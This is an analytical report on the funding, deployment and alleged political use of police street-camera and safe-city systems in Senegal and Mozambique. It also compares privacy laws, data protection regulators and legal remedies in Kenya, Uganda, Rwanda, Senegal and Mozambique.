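The loan was probably cheap. AidData assumes Eximbank's usual terms for this type of lending, which are 2% interest over 20 years with no repayments for the first five, whereas Uganda pays 8% interest on its camera loan. On those terms, Senegal began repaying in February 2023 and will finish in 2038, so governments after Sall's will make most of the repayments.

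### The protests of 2021 to 2024

Security forces arrested Sonko on 3 March 2021 on his way to court in Dakar to answer a rape accusation, which he called a political plot. Protests broke out at once in Dakar and other cities and lasted several days. The security forces dispersed them very brutally, according to *Les nervis du pouvoir*, a 2025 French report on the armed civilians who appeared beside the police.

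In May 2023 a court gave Sonko a suspended six-month sentence in a separate case about his remarks on a minister, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights*. On 1 June another court acquitted him of rape but sentenced him to two years in prison for "corrupting youth". The protests that followed lasted about a week, and Amnesty International counted at least 23 deaths. On 28 July gendarmes arrested Sonko on charges of fomenting insurrection, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2024*.

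The Constitutional Council then kept him out of the presidential election because of the defamation sentence. The vote was due on 25 February 2024, but Sall postponed it three weeks beforehand. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms around the world, reported bans on demonstrations, excessive force, arrests and killings of protesters. The Constitutional Council ruled the delay unlawful, and Senegal voted on 24 March. Senegalese civil society groups put the deaths over the three years at about 65.

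Niang writes that 2,000 members of Sonko's party, PASTEF, were among those arrested. Human Rights Watch's *Senegal*, published shortly before the election, refers to "hundreds of political opponents" in prison. Both figures can be right, since police release many of the people they arrest at protests, but it seems unlikely that all 2,000 were party members.

Niang is also the main source for the claim that the cameras helped police make these arrests. He writes that the authorities used the safe city system to arrest many rioters, including some at the University of Dakar. Protesters there, he says, did not know that the cameras could "unmask" them with "the embedded ELTE technology".

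As a lecturer at that university, he may well have heard about such arrests from people who saw them. But he names no arrested person, police officer or court case, and his technical explanation is wrong. Huawei's eLTE is a private radio network based on the 4G mobile standard. It can carry a camera's pictures to a command centre, but it cannot reveal a covered face. The West African Development Bank (BOAD) helped finance an eLTE network for Senegal's electricity company. BOAD's *Financements approuvés en 2025* (2026), which also lists loans from earlier years, describes it as a high-speed communications network.

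Police could still have identified some masked protesters. Some facial recognition software can match a face from the eyes and forehead, though with more errors. An operator can also follow someone from camera to camera until the mask comes off, which needs no facial recognition. Niang writes that Senegal's cameras come with facial recognition software. Uganda's police said publicly in 2020 that they had used facial recognition on protesters, but Senegal's police do not seem to have said the same.

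Court records don't settle whether police used camera footage to find protesters, because many of the cases never reached a verdict. In early March 2024 parliament passed an amnesty for offences connected with the protests since February 2021, which also protected members of the security forces who had shot protesters. The amnesty freed hundreds of detainees, including Sonko and Faye, and prosecutors no longer had to show a judge how police had found them. The scarcity of trials that mention camera footage is therefore weak evidence that police didn't use it.

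The camera system was new and perhaps unfinished in March 2021, so it may have played little part in the first arrests. By June 2023 the police had had at least two years to learn to use it.

Most of the video evidence that became public shows the conduct of the security forces and their helpers. Amnesty International used footage of the June 2023 protests to work out where in Dakar police may have carried out an extrajudicial execution. Videos shared on social media showed armed men in civilian clothes chasing protesters in pickup trucks. The head of public security, Ibrahima Diop, blamed "occult forces" from abroad that he said had infiltrated the demonstrations, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Condamnation du leader de l'opposition Ousmane Sonko*. On 14 June the interior minister announced an inquiry into the armed men.

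Similar trucks had appeared in March 2021. *Les nervis du pouvoir* reports that they had no number plates and followed close behind police vehicles, and that witnesses identified some as belonging to the education ministry. Plate readers cannot identify vehicles without plates, but ordinary footage from Dakar's main roads could have shown where the trucks came from and where they went afterwards. As in Kenya, the authorities do not seem to have published the results of any search of such footage.

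Internet shutdowns are much better documented than camera searches. The government cut mobile internet during the protests of June 2023 and again in February 2024, after Sall postponed the election. CIVICUS's *Overcoming Digital Repression in Senegal* examines how civil society groups coped with digital repression around the election. Millions of people notice a shutdown within minutes, but a search of camera footage can stay hidden, so searches may be more common than the documentation suggests.

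### Whether Senegal needs the cameras

In its announcement, the institute names Senegal and Zambia as countries that use mass surveillance despite having "no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges". The claim that there is no terrorist threat is too strong for Senegal.

When the government signed the 2018 loan, jihadists had recently attacked hotels in the capitals of Mali and Burkina Faso and a beach resort at Grand-Bassam in Ivory Coast. Dakar has many hotels popular with foreigners, and Saly is a beach resort much like Grand-Bassam. In July 2018 a Dakar court convicted more than ten people in Senegal's largest terrorism trial. It gave the longest sentence, 20 years, to a man it linked to the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram.

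The jihadist threat has since moved closer to Senegal. On 1 July 2025, fighters from JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel, attacked several towns in western Mali, including Diboli, which is just across the river from the Senegalese town of Kidira. From September, JNIM also attacked fuel convoys on their way into Mali, including trucks coming from Senegal. Senegal itself does not seem to have suffered a major jihadist attack, but its government would be negligent to wait for one before preparing.

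A real threat does not by itself justify these particular cameras. None of the places on Niang's list is in the eastern regions that border Mali. The nearest, Touba, is almost 400 kilometres from Kidira. Cameras in Dakar cannot stop armed men from crossing a river in the east. Soldiers, border posts and informers would probably do more to stop them.

The better argument for the cameras is that they might help prevent an attack in Dakar or Saly. Live facial recognition could warn police that a known jihadist was in the city, if they already had a usable photograph. Recordings would be more useful after an attack, to trace where the attackers had stayed and who had helped them. This is a reasonable case for cameras around hotels, stations and government buildings, but a weaker one for watching whole districts.

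The case that the cameras reduce crime rests on targets rather than results. In December 2024 BOAD (2024) approved a loan to extend Dakar's cameras, and expected it to raise the "crime prevention rate" in the city and its region to 80% and to cover at least 70% of sensitive areas. SenePlus' *La BOAD alloue 30 milliards de FCFA au Sénégal* gives the same targets. Neither source explains how to measure a crime prevention rate or gives a starting figure. To calculate the rate, police would need to know how many crimes would have happened without the cameras, and without a starting figure nobody could tell how much the project had changed it.

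Senegal does have robberies, drug trafficking and other serious crime, although it records few murders by regional standards. The researchers would have had stronger support for the narrower claim that nobody has shown the threat to be large enough, or the cameras effective enough, to justify filming everyone.

### More cameras under the former opposition

Faye took office in April 2024 and made Sonko prime minister. Many of their supporters had been in prison weeks earlier, which gave the new government an obvious reason to investigate how the police had used the cameras, but it borrowed money to expand the camera system instead.

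The loan of December 2024 was for 30 billion CFA francs (about US$48 million). It was to add cameras in Dakar, extend the network to outlying towns and put new functions into the software. It would also create 26 secondary operating sites, 24 of them in local police stations and two in district command posts, according to Financial Afrik's *La BOAD a frôlé 1000 milliards de FCFA d'engagements en 2024* (2024). With pictures available in local stations, officers could reach an incident sooner. Many more officers would also be able to watch the streets, which makes it harder to check who is looking at what. (BOAD's documents call the system "vidéo-projection", apparently a slip for "vidéoprotection", the usual French official term for camera surveillance, so a search for cameras can easily miss the loan.)

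In 2025 BOAD approved another 40 billion francs (about US$70 million) for the communications of the police and other internal security forces. In *Strengthening the electronic communications capacities of the internal security forces*, BOAD also promises "a comprehensive video surveillance system" and 100% coverage of Dakar, Diamniadio and Saly. A radio network might reach every street in the three cities, but cameras almost certainly won't.

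| Date | Lender | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | China Eximbank | 225 million yuan | Interior ministry radio network, with 120 cameras |
| 2016 (project launch) | China Eximbank | US$85 million | Government broadband network and data centre |
| February 2018 | China Eximbank | 1.05 billion yuan, plus a Chinese grant of 200 million | Smart Senegal, including the safe city system |
| December 2024 | BOAD | 30 billion CFA francs | More cameras in Dakar and its suburbs |
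| 2025 | BOAD | 40 billion CFA francs | Cameras and communications in Dakar, Diamniadio and Saly |

The two BOAD loans come to about US$118 million. Even if only half of that pays for cameras and control rooms, that half is probably more than Sall's government spent on the original safe city system. However, BOAD's lists show what its board approved, and the government may draw the money slowly or not in full. SenePlus wrote in 2024 that the bank had already paid out the funds, but it seems to have confused approval with payment.

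At least part of the second project was finished by the autumn of 2026, when Dakar hosted the Youth Olympic Games. Cissé (2026), in *JOJ 2026 : Au cœur du dispositif sécuritaire de haute technologie*, reports that police had cameras at all the competition sites in Dakar, Diamniadio and Saly, and at the athletes' accommodation. The project also extended the police radio network down the coast, re-equipped the operations centre for the games and set up a joint police and gendarmerie call centre for the emergency number 112. Police also flew drones over the sites. The article is full of praise for the police commissioner in charge, Katime Touré, and credits the technology with much of the calm. That calm is poor evidence for or against the technology, because the games had heavy security and no known attack.

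A Chinese company, CENTIC, carried out the work with Huawei as its technical partner. Senegal stayed with Huawei even though it no longer depended on a Chinese loan and was presumably freer to choose another supplier. One likely reason is that new cameras have to work with the software and control rooms that police already have, which gives the first supplier an advantage over competitors. The choice is in tension with the digital sovereignty that the new government promised in its technology plan, the New Technological Deal.

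The government has also planned a traffic camera network to detect and punish driving offences in Dakar, with message signs and a control centre, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Senegal Moves Toward Smart Transport for Safer Mobility*. Njoya (2024), in *Senegal Partners with Huawei to Digitize Traffic Management and Boost Road Safety*, reported that the transport minister, Malick Ndiaye, discussed the project with Huawei's regional president on 29 November 2024 and agreed on a plan to cover the whole Dakar region. The system would have to read number plates, as Rwanda's does, to send fines to the right drivers. Police could therefore have a log of car journeys in the capital even without facial recognition.

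Senegal's new leaders have not explained publicly why they kept a system that Niang says police used against the new leaders' supporters. Some of the plans may date from Sall's time, and any government would have had to meet the deadline for the Youth Olympics. The attacks in Mali also made it harder to argue for less surveillance. The new leaders may also see the cameras as more useful now that they control the police.

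The government does not seem to have published an audit of the system or set any new limit on how police may search the footage since 2024. Senegal has had a data protection law and a commission to enforce it since well before Smart Senegal. But Niang, writing in October 2025, found that the country had not yet publicly debated whether the cameras help governments spy on their opponents.

By June 2026 Sonko was no longer prime minister. The interior minister in Ahmadou Al Aminou Lô's new government named citizens' safety, the rule of law and closeness to the public as his priorities, according to *Mouhamadou Makhtar Cissé fixe le cap*, an article on the Senegalese site Leral. allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reported that in October he announced a special programme of buildings, equipment, housing and health care for the police, which still needed approval from the prime minister and then the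 president.

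## Mozambique's cameras and the political opposition

Mozambique's camera system is about as large as Senegal's, with 450 cameras in Maputo, the capital, and the neighbouring city of Matola. But there is little evidence that the cameras have ever worked. The government of Frelimo, the party that has ruled since independence in 1975, reportedly bought them as part of a project to intercept phone calls and messages. The IDS report's best-known finding on the country is that the cameras stand where the political opposition is concentrated.

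### A contract through the president's son

In May 2016 the independent newspaper @Verdade revealed the interception project. Global Voices' *The Government of Mozambique is "Spying on its Citizens", According to @Verdade* (2016) reports that the Casa Militar, the president's military staff, bought the system between 2012 and 2014, and that ZTE installed it. The system could collect calls, text messages, emails and social media traffic without a judge's approval. The deal went through Msumbiji Investment Limited, a company owned by the family of Armando Guebuza, who was president until January 2015. His son Mussumbuluku was the company's chief executive.

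Over the following weeks, another newspaper, Canal de Moçambique, reported that the government had begun installing 450 cameras in Maputo and Matola under the same project. Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique* (2016) reports that Msumbiji had won that work without any competing offers and subcontracted it to ZTE. Canal de Moçambique accepted that the award might have been legal, because procurement law exempts some national security purchases from tender. That exemption doesn't explain why the state needed the president's son as an intermediary.

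The government did face an armed enemy in Renamo, a former rebel movement and then the largest opposition party, which fought the army on and off from 2013 to 2016. Nhanale and Nhamirre's *Surveillance as a mechanism of political control in Mozambique* describes how President Guebuza's government secretly borrowed well over US$1 billion, largely for maritime security. Guebuza later testified that parliament had no oversight of the deal because it concerned state security and because parliament included Renamo, which he considered an enemy of the state. Given that view, he was unlikely to show MPs a contract for interception equipment.

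@Verdade put the cost of the interception system at about US$140 million, of which 8% went on commissions, or about US$11 million. (The English translation on Global Voices says "eighty percent", but the Portuguese original says eight.)

Most of the US$140 million must have paid for interception equipment rather than cameras. Divided among 450 cameras, it comes to US$311,000 each, more than three times the Kenyan price. At the Rwandan and Kenyan prices per camera, the whole network would have cost between about US$8 million and US$41 million. The US$140 million may not include the cameras at all, since the published summary of @Verdade's report doesn't mention them.

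### Cameras that nobody seemed to run

White metal poles with cameras on top appeared suddenly in Maputo's streets in 2016, and officials struggled to say whose they were. *Como fortalecer a segurança pública em Moçambique* (Franze, Maloa and Maloa, 2022) records their answers. João Matlombe, then the city councillor for transport, said the cameras would reduce crime but the city had not designed the project. A police spokesman said it didn't belong to the police either. The interior minister, Basílio Monteiro, then confirmed that it was a government project, but did not give its cost or name the companies.

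The confusion makes sense if the Casa Militar bought the cameras, because it answers to the president and not to the city or the police. The confusion also suggests that the people who would normally use street cameras had little part in planning them.

Three years later, the police still had no footage from the cameras. Between September and December 2019, Franze and colleagues interviewed ten officers on duty at police stations in Maputo and Matola. One inspector said the cameras did not work because of a dispute over whether a private company or the state should manage them. Another confirmed that ZTE had supplied the equipment and that it was not yet operating, but he didn't know why.

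Ten officers are a small sample, and officers at a police station might not know if the president's staff were watching the footage in another building. But these officers dealt with armed robberies and kidnappings every day and had good reason to want it. If the cameras did work, the state was withholding the footage from the people investigating the crimes that officials had used to justify the cameras.

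In April 2017, four hooded gunmen stopped a police vehicle in central Maputo and took two prisoners convicted of kidnapping and murder. Both were found dead two days later. The gunmen's car had no number plates, but it had been heading towards Avenida 25 de Setembro, one of the roads where the inspector said there were cameras. Ordinary footage could have shown police its route. Franze and colleagues list the case among the crimes whose perpetrators remained unknown.

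The second inspector said the cameras film by day and night at up to 3 megapixels, can record sound, and connect to a system that keeps the material for 90 days. A 3-megapixel picture is about 2,000 pixels wide. If it covers a street 20 metres across, a face is only about 15 pixels wide, and facial recognition software generally needs several times as many. A camera aimed at a gateway four metres wide would capture about 75 pixels per face, which could be enough. From most street positions, these cameras would therefore be better at showing what someone wore or which car they got into than at identifying a stranger.

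None of the accounts from before 2026 seems to mention facial or number plate recognition on the 450 cameras. The institute calls Mozambique's cameras "smart", so its researchers may know of software the government added later.

| Date | Reported state of the system | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2014 | Casa Militar buys the interception system | Global Voices |
| 2014 | ZTE starts the project, which includes 450 cameras | Nhanale and Nhamirre |
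| Mid-2016 | Installation under way in Maputo and Matola | Global Voices |
| November 2019 | Cameras installed on main roads but not working | Franze and colleagues |

No count of working cameras has been published for any later date. Nhanale and Nhamirre, whose chapter covers events up to 2024, repeat the figure of 450 from the earlier reporting. Even if every camera now works, the network is small compared with the typical purchase of 2,000 to 5,000 cameras given in the IDS report, according to ADF.

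### Traffic cameras and a gas site in Cabo Delgado

Maputo's city government had a separate plan for traffic cameras to catch drivers who sped, ran red lights or used a phone at the wheel. In August 2016 it was collecting proposals for the system, which would include a control room and mobile units. The city expected to finish building it by 2018, but Franze and colleagues write that the project did not go ahead.

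The national government has revived the idea. In June 2026 the Council of Ministers approved a new road traffic code that provides for road cameras and a licence that drivers can lose by collecting penalty points. Xinhua's *Mozambique moves to introduce points-based driver's licenses and road surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that the cameras are only for traffic enforcement. Police could still use the plate records for other purposes, as they could with those from Rwanda's speed cameras.

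The government had not announced a timetable or a budget for the cameras, which will compete for money with road building and repairs. Prime Minister Benvinda Levi has said the country needs 154 billion meticais (US$2.2 billion) by 2029 to build and repair roads and bridges, 360 Mozambique reported. In 2016 Matlombe could not say who had designed the cameras in his city, and in January 2025 he became the national transport minister.

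The security case for cameras is strongest in Cabo Delgado, the northern province where Islamist insurgents have fought the state since October 2017. There seems to be no public record of a police camera network there. The only documented purchase is by TotalEnergies, the French oil and gas company, which plans to use 120 cameras and 30 kilometres of fibre-optic cable to protect the perimeter fence of its gas project in Palma, according to Lusa's *Mozambique* (2026). The project will have more than a quarter as many cameras as the number reported for Maputo and Matola together, but they will guard an industrial site rather than public streets.

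The state may have bought surveillance equipment for the province without announcing it. The Centre for Public Integrity, a Mozambican anti-corruption group that Nhanale and Nhamirre cite, put national security spending from 2018 to 2022 at US$1.69 billion and found little accountability for it. A few hundred cameras would be easy to miss in a total that large.

### Where the cameras stand

The institute's announcement, as IPS published it, has only one sentence on Mozambique, which says the smart cameras are "in locations where political opposition is concentrated". It doesn't name any districts or explain how the researchers reached the finding, so readers can't judge how strong the evidence is. A comparison of all the camera sites with election results would be strong evidence. Interviews with activists who had noticed cameras near their offices would be much weaker, because people tend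 to notice the cameras that worry them.

Later coverage broadened the finding. In *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, a May 2026 Global Voices article, Bencherif writes that the researchers examined installations "across several cities". He says cameras cluster where opposition parties organise, where protests have taken place and where the press has annoyed the government, and not where ordinary crime is highest. The announcement makes the claim only for Mozambique and doesn't compare the sites with crime rates. Bencherif also refers to "the IDS mapping", but the "mapping" in the report's subtitle may mean only a survey of what governments bought.

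The locations of the known cameras don't fit the finding well at the level of whole cities. After the 2013 local elections, an opposition party governed Beira, Quelimane and Nampula, three of the largest cities outside the capital region. Renamo's support was also strongest in the centre and north. The government put its cameras in Maputo and Matola, which Frelimo governed. Podemos, the party that overtook Renamo as the main opposition in 2024, did not exist when the cameras were installed.

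The finding is more plausible within the capital region. The opposition won about 40% of the vote in both Maputo and Matola in 2013. Maputo also had violent protests over food and fuel prices in 2008 and 2010, organised partly by text message. Nhanale and Nhamirre connect those protests with the government's decision in 2010 to make people register their SIM cards. A government that responded to unrest by registering phones might well have wanted cameras where the protests took place, regardless of how residents voted.

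But traffic may be a simpler explanation for the cameras' locations. The inspector who spoke to Franze and colleagues named the avenues 24 de Julho, 25 de Setembro, Julius Nyerere, Eduardo Mondlane, Marginal and Moçambique, as well as National Road 4, which runs through Matola towards South Africa. Nhanale and Nhamirre add parts of National Road 1, the main route north. These are some of the busiest roads in the country. The *Maputo African Cities Report 2025* (2026) describes Maputo as Mozambique's political, financial and commercial centre, with one of the largest ports on Africa's east coast, and Matola as the main industrial centre. Someone planning only for traffic would have picked many of the same roads. Protesters also choose wide central avenues, so cameras there will film demonstrations even if nobody placed them for that purpose.

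Crime could explain the choice of cities too. Mozambique recorded 205 kidnappings for ransom between 2011 and early 2025, and 89% of them were in Maputo City (133) or the surrounding Maputo Province (49), whose capital is Matola. The interior minister gave these figures to parliament, and *Another Era of Promises and Little Action* (2025), a paper from the Mozambican human rights group CDD, cites them. The worst year was 2013, when the Casa Militar was buying the system. Police figures in the article by Franze and colleagues put 29 of that year's 37 kidnappings in Maputo and the other eight in Matola.

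However, the Casa Militar bought the cameras through a project for intercepting communications, and three years after installation police officers were complaining that they could not use them. A government that bought cameras to catch kidnappers would be expected to give detectives the footage. Who bought the cameras is therefore better evidence of a political purpose than where they were installed.

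(President Daniel Chapo said in May 2026 that police had received no reports of kidnappings so far that year, Lusa reported. Nobody seems to have credited the street cameras, and families sometimes pay a ransom without telling the police.)

Researchers could test the finding properly by counting the cameras in each neighbourhood of Maputo and checking whether areas with more opposition voters had more cameras than areas with similar traffic and crime but fewer opposition voters. The city has seven municipal districts and 63 neighbourhoods, enough for a useful comparison. Researchers would need to use votes from the 2013 and 2014 elections, the latest results planners had when ZTE put up the poles. If the pattern disappeared after allowing for main roads, the finding would only mean that cameras and opposition supporters are both common in the middle of a large city.

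### After the October 2024 election

Mozambique held a general election on 9 October 2024. The authorities declared Chapo, the Frelimo candidate, the winner, but his main rival, Venâncio Mondlane, also claimed victory. Podemos, then a small party, had backed Mondlane. Ten days after the vote, gunmen in Maputo shot dead Elvino Dias, a lawyer for Mondlane, and Paulo Guambe, an election agent for Podemos. SAIIA (2025), a South African research institute, notes that they died two days before a demonstration Podemos had planned.

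Protests over the result continued until Chapo's inauguration in January 2025, according to BTI (2026), a German foundation's index of political change. Police fired live ammunition and tear gas. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Mozambique 2024* reports that at least 277 people had died and 600 had been injured by 29 December 2024.

Killings of opposition figures also continued. Unidentified gunmen, some in security force uniforms, shot dead at least ten opposition party officials between October 2024 and March 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Mozambique* (2026). The authorities have not held anyone accountable.

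No published source seems to show that the killers or the police used street cameras to find any of these people. Dias and Guambe were well-known figures travelling by car at night in the centre of the capital, and a team could have followed them without cameras. Working cameras could have helped the investigation by recording the two vehicles that witnesses said had blocked their car, but police do not seem to have published any such footage.

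The state had other ways to limit the protests. Mobile internet access failed repeatedly during them. Amnesty International's *Protest Under Attack* (2025) examines what the security forces did between 21 October 2024 and 24 January 2025, and whether internet providers helped to cut people off. Amnesty sent its findings to the communications ministry, the regulator and four companies, including the mobile operators Vodacom, Tmcel and Movitel, but none had replied by publication. In December 2025 the government adopted a decree setting out how to suspend phone and internet networks when the authorities see an "imminent risk" to security, according to CDD's *Legalizing the blocking of telecommunications networks is a democratic setback*.

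A shutdown makes it harder for people to organise, but it also leaves the state with fewer messages to intercept. The authorities' use of one at the height of the protests suggests that they cared more about stopping communication than monitoring it.

### Informers, neighbourhood chiefs and phones

The most detailed allegations about how the state finds its critics appeared in June 2026 in Mozambique Exposed, an investigation coordinated by Forbidden Stories. Thirty journalists from ten news organisations worked on it for five months and carried out nearly 100 interviews. RFI's *Mozambique police accused of using spy networks to pursue government critics* covers the National Criminal Investigation Service, known as Sernic. Sernic investigates ordinary crime, but rights defenders describe it as a political police force.

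Amilcar Francisco is an activist with Anamola, the party Mondlane founded in 2025. He told RFI that a group of men forced him into an unmarked car in late April and beat him with iron bars. He recognised one of them as a Sernic officer but did not know his name. "They have spies everywhere," said Francisco, who was sure that a member of his own party had betrayed him.

Neighbourhood chiefs are another source of information. Residents must tell their local chief when they move house, where they are going and why. Several people told the journalists that the chiefs always come from Frelimo and often lead its local meetings. One chief admitted that he sometimes passed information to the authorities. The police can use such a network to learn where an activist sleeps and who visits, which a camera on a main avenue can't show.

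Borges Nhamirre, a researcher at the Institute for Security Studies, told RFI that Sernic tracks people down in streets and bars, and that data protection in Mozambique is extremely weak. RFI reports that some of this tracking relies on telephone surveillance. The state owns one of the three mobile operators, and a Frelimo holding company owns 20% of another, Movitel. Customers therefore have little reason to expect these two companies to refuse to hand over data, though the ownership does not prove that they do so.

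RFI's article describes the use of informers and phones but does not mention street cameras, even though Nhamirre knew about them. He and a co-author described the 450 cameras in the chapter on political surveillance. RFI may have left out part of what he said, but if Sernic regularly used the cameras to find activists, an investigation of this size would probably have uncovered it.

The same article describes the case of Américo Sebastião, a timber businessman whom armed men abducted in central Mozambique in July 2016. Someone used his bank card for nearly ten days afterwards. A judicial source in Portugal said that police had recovered bank camera footage that could have identified the people using the card, and that Portuguese investigators had passed on several leads. The Mozambican authorities never followed up, a problem that more cameras would not have solved.

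Neither Sernic nor the government answered the journalists' requests for comment.

Mondlane went on trial in Maputo in November 2026 on five charges over the protests. The charges include terrorism, according to Euronews' *Líder da oposição de Moçambique acusado de terrorismo por distúrbios pós-eleições* (2026). The trial might have shown whether police used camera footage to identify protesters or connect them with him, but the evidence reported in the press in its first weeks came mostly from witnesses. One witness, code-named C04, testified remotely on 3 December with a distorted voice. The witness described several contacts with someone who claimed to speak for Mondlane, encouraged more intense protests and supplied logistics, according to Jornal Notícias' *Testemunha assume ter liderado manifestantes* (2026).

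AllAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026) reports that Mondlane accuses prosecutors of fabricating testimony about the deaths of police officers in the province of Zambézia, and says the testimony contradicts what the provincial police first reported. It also reports that the court refused his lawyers' request to reveal the identities of the protected witnesses. In Observador's *Julgamento de Mondlane* (2026), Anamola calls on the court to check the police testimony against the videos and documents in the case. Observador doesn't say who recorded the videos, which could have come from phones, television crews or street cameras.

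On the day C04 testified, Chapo told a rally in KaMavota, a municipal district of Maputo, that residents should be vigilant and report any strange behaviour to the local authorities, according to Jornal Notícias' *CIDADE DE MAPUTO* (2026). The local authority who receives such a report in Maputo may be a neighbourhood chief from the ruling party, so the appeal may not be the routine request for help against crime that it would be in most countries.

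## Laws and remedies in the five countries

When the IDS report came out, Wakabi said that large-scale camera surveillance was not "legal, necessary or proportionate" to the aim of providing security, IPS reported. His words refer to a standard test in human rights law, under which a state may interfere with someone's privacy only if a clear law allows it, the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and the harm is in proportion to the benefit.

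All five countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights does not mention privacy, but a 2019 declaration by the commission that oversees it applies much the same test. In *Surveillance Law in Africa*, an earlier review of six countries including Kenya and Senegal, Roberts took his criteria from similar international and African documents.

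### A street camera under the test

Wakabi argues correctly that recording, analysing and keeping people's faces without their consent interferes with their privacy, though an interference is not necessarily a violation. Police can't ask every pedestrian for consent, so a law has to set the limits instead.

To pass the legality part of the test, that law must be public and reasonably precise. It should specify whom police may put on a watchlist, where they may use face matching, who may search old footage and when they must delete it. A contract with Huawei doesn't meet this requirement, and neither do the internal procedures that Rwanda's police cite, because the public can't read them.

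In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020 over their use of live facial recognition, although the country had a data protection law, an active regulator and a published code for cameras. The judges found that officers still had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the system. None of the five African governments seems to have published rules as detailed as those the court found inadequate.

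To show that surveillance is necessary, a government needs evidence that the cameras help and that something less intrusive would not work as well. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the cameras had reduced crime, so necessity is hard to show for surveillance of a whole city. It is easier to show for a narrow use, such as searching recordings after a bombing. Often an ordinary recording will be enough, without software that identifies everyone in it.

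Proportionality means weighing the benefit of surveillance against the harm to everyone the camera films. Suppose police watch the entrance of a Dakar hotel for ten known jihadists and delete every face that doesn't match. They interfere with the privacy of thousands of people, but briefly. If they compare every face in Nairobi with the national identity register and keep the results for months, they create a record of where ordinary people go. Roberts similarly accepts digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals, but not thousands of smart cameras aimed at people suspected of no crime.

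The purpose of a search also matters. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia because police had used facial recognition to find and arrest a man who had protested peacefully and alone on the Moscow metro. Neither European ruling binds an African court, though Kenyan judges often consider foreign judgments.

Wakabi's verdict is therefore too broad in one respect. A camera network without a proper law fails the test however the police use it, but particular uses could still be necessary and proportionate. The British judges thought that the South Wales police had used their system proportionately, and ruled against them on other grounds. Mutuma (2025), who teaches law at the University of Nairobi, takes a more favourable view of the technology than Wakabi does. In *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, he argues that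 its benefits outweigh its drawbacks if governments address concerns about how they buy it and how they store and use the data. He also finds that governments have not put the necessary protections in place, so he and Wakabi disagree mainly about what good laws could achieve.

### Privacy rights and data protection laws

Four of the five countries have a general data protection law. Mozambique has only a bill.

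| Country | Privacy in the constitution | Data protection law | Police and national security | Supervising body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | General right (Article 31) | 2019 | Exempt where necessary for national security or the public interest | Data Commissioner |
| Uganda | General right (Article 27) | 2019 | No consent needed for security, policing or public duties | Personal Data Protection Office |
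| Rwanda | General right (Article 23) | 2021 | Public bodies may use data to carry out their duties | National Cyber Security Authority |
| Senegal | Communications and the home (Articles 13 and 16) | 2008 | Government regulation required, after the regulator's opinion | Personal Data Commission (CDP) |
| Mozambique | General right (Article 41) | None | Bill allows waivers for defence and public security | None yet |

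Kenya's national security exemption is wider than it looks, because regulations from 2021 treat the police, the army and the intelligence service as national security bodies and count any data they process for their work as national security processing. The police can therefore argue that the data protection law does not apply to their cameras. The constitution still applies, and it allows parliament to limit privacy only by law and only as far as is reasonable in an open and democratic society.

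Uganda's law, as written, restricts the police more. It lets them investigate crime without asking for consent to use people's data, but still requires them to keep that data accurate and secure.

Senegal's law is the oldest and in one way the strictest. It requires public and private organisations to notify the regulator or get its authorisation, according to a summary by the legal information service DataGuidance. For files on public security or criminal investigations, the government must issue a regulation after hearing the regulator's reasoned opinion. No such regulation for the Smart Senegal cameras seems to be public. If none exists, the government ignored the law it already had, and a new law wouldn't fix that.

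Mozambique's constitution protects privacy and calls for a law on computerised personal data, but parliament has not passed one, according to *Data Protection in Mozambique*, a guide from the international law firm DLA Piper. For now the country relies on its Electronic Transactions Act, which requires any organisation that handles personal data to have a data protection officer. Lourino Chemane, the head of the technology regulator, told Lusa in August 2026 that the first inspections found many organisations had still not met the act's requirements.

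The laws also differ in how they treat biometric data, such as face scans. Kenya and Rwanda class biometric data as sensitive, which brings stricter conditions, and Senegal requires the commission's authorisation for biometric files. Uganda's list of specially protected data includes political opinions and health but leaves out biometrics. The definition in Mozambique's bill also leaves out biometrics, judging by the law firm PLMJ's *Personal Data Protection Bill* (2025).

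None of the five countries seems to have a law written specifically for police street cameras or facial recognition. Kenya's interior ministry circulated a draft camera policy in 2019, but a policy would not have the force of a statute. Mozambique is the only one without a data protection law, yet it has written the most new rules on cameras. Its bill has specific rules on video surveillance, and its new road code, according to Xinhua, limits road cameras to traffic enforcement.

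### How independent the regulators are

Kenya's Data Commissioner has the most protection from political pressure of the three East African regulators. The president appoints the commissioner with parliament's approval for a single six-year term, so the commissioner does not need to seek reappointment. Uganda's regulator is part of the National Information Technology Authority, which builds and runs government computer systems. Rwanda's regulator is the agency that defends the country's networks against attack. It works with the police on security but would also have to investigate them.

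Digital Watch, a service that follows internet policy, calls Senegal's commission independent and the country's rules "relatively mature on paper". Its members include judges, a lawyer and a human rights representative as well as the president's appointees. The previous government nevertheless cut mobile internet in 2023 and 2024.

Mozambique's bill would give the job to the existing technology regulator, and a council chaired by the prime minister would set the strategy. The regulator and council would be unlikely to resist much if the president's military staff, who reportedly bought the Maputo cameras, claimed the exemption for public security.

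A regulator can have good powers and still not use them on the police. None of the four existing regulators seems to have published an inspection of a police camera network. Experience from the pandemic is also discouraging. Kenya and Uganda had both just passed data protection laws when ARTICLE 19 Eastern Africa, KICTANet and Pollicy examined their coronavirus contact-tracing apps. The three groups found that the apps did not comply with privacy standards, even though the apps involved none of the secrecy that surrounds police work.

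### What a wrongly identified person can do

A person arrested after a false face match must learn of the match before seeking a remedy. None of the five countries seems to require police to tell a suspect that software produced the lead, and officers may say only that they had information. The mistake may come to light only if the case reaches court and the defence asks where the lead came from.

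Someone in Nairobi who did find out could complain to the Data Commissioner, who can order compensation, including for distress. The police would probably answer that national security exempts them. The person could then petition the High Court under the constitution, or complain about the arrest itself to the Independent Policing Oversight Authority, a civilian body that investigates police misconduct.

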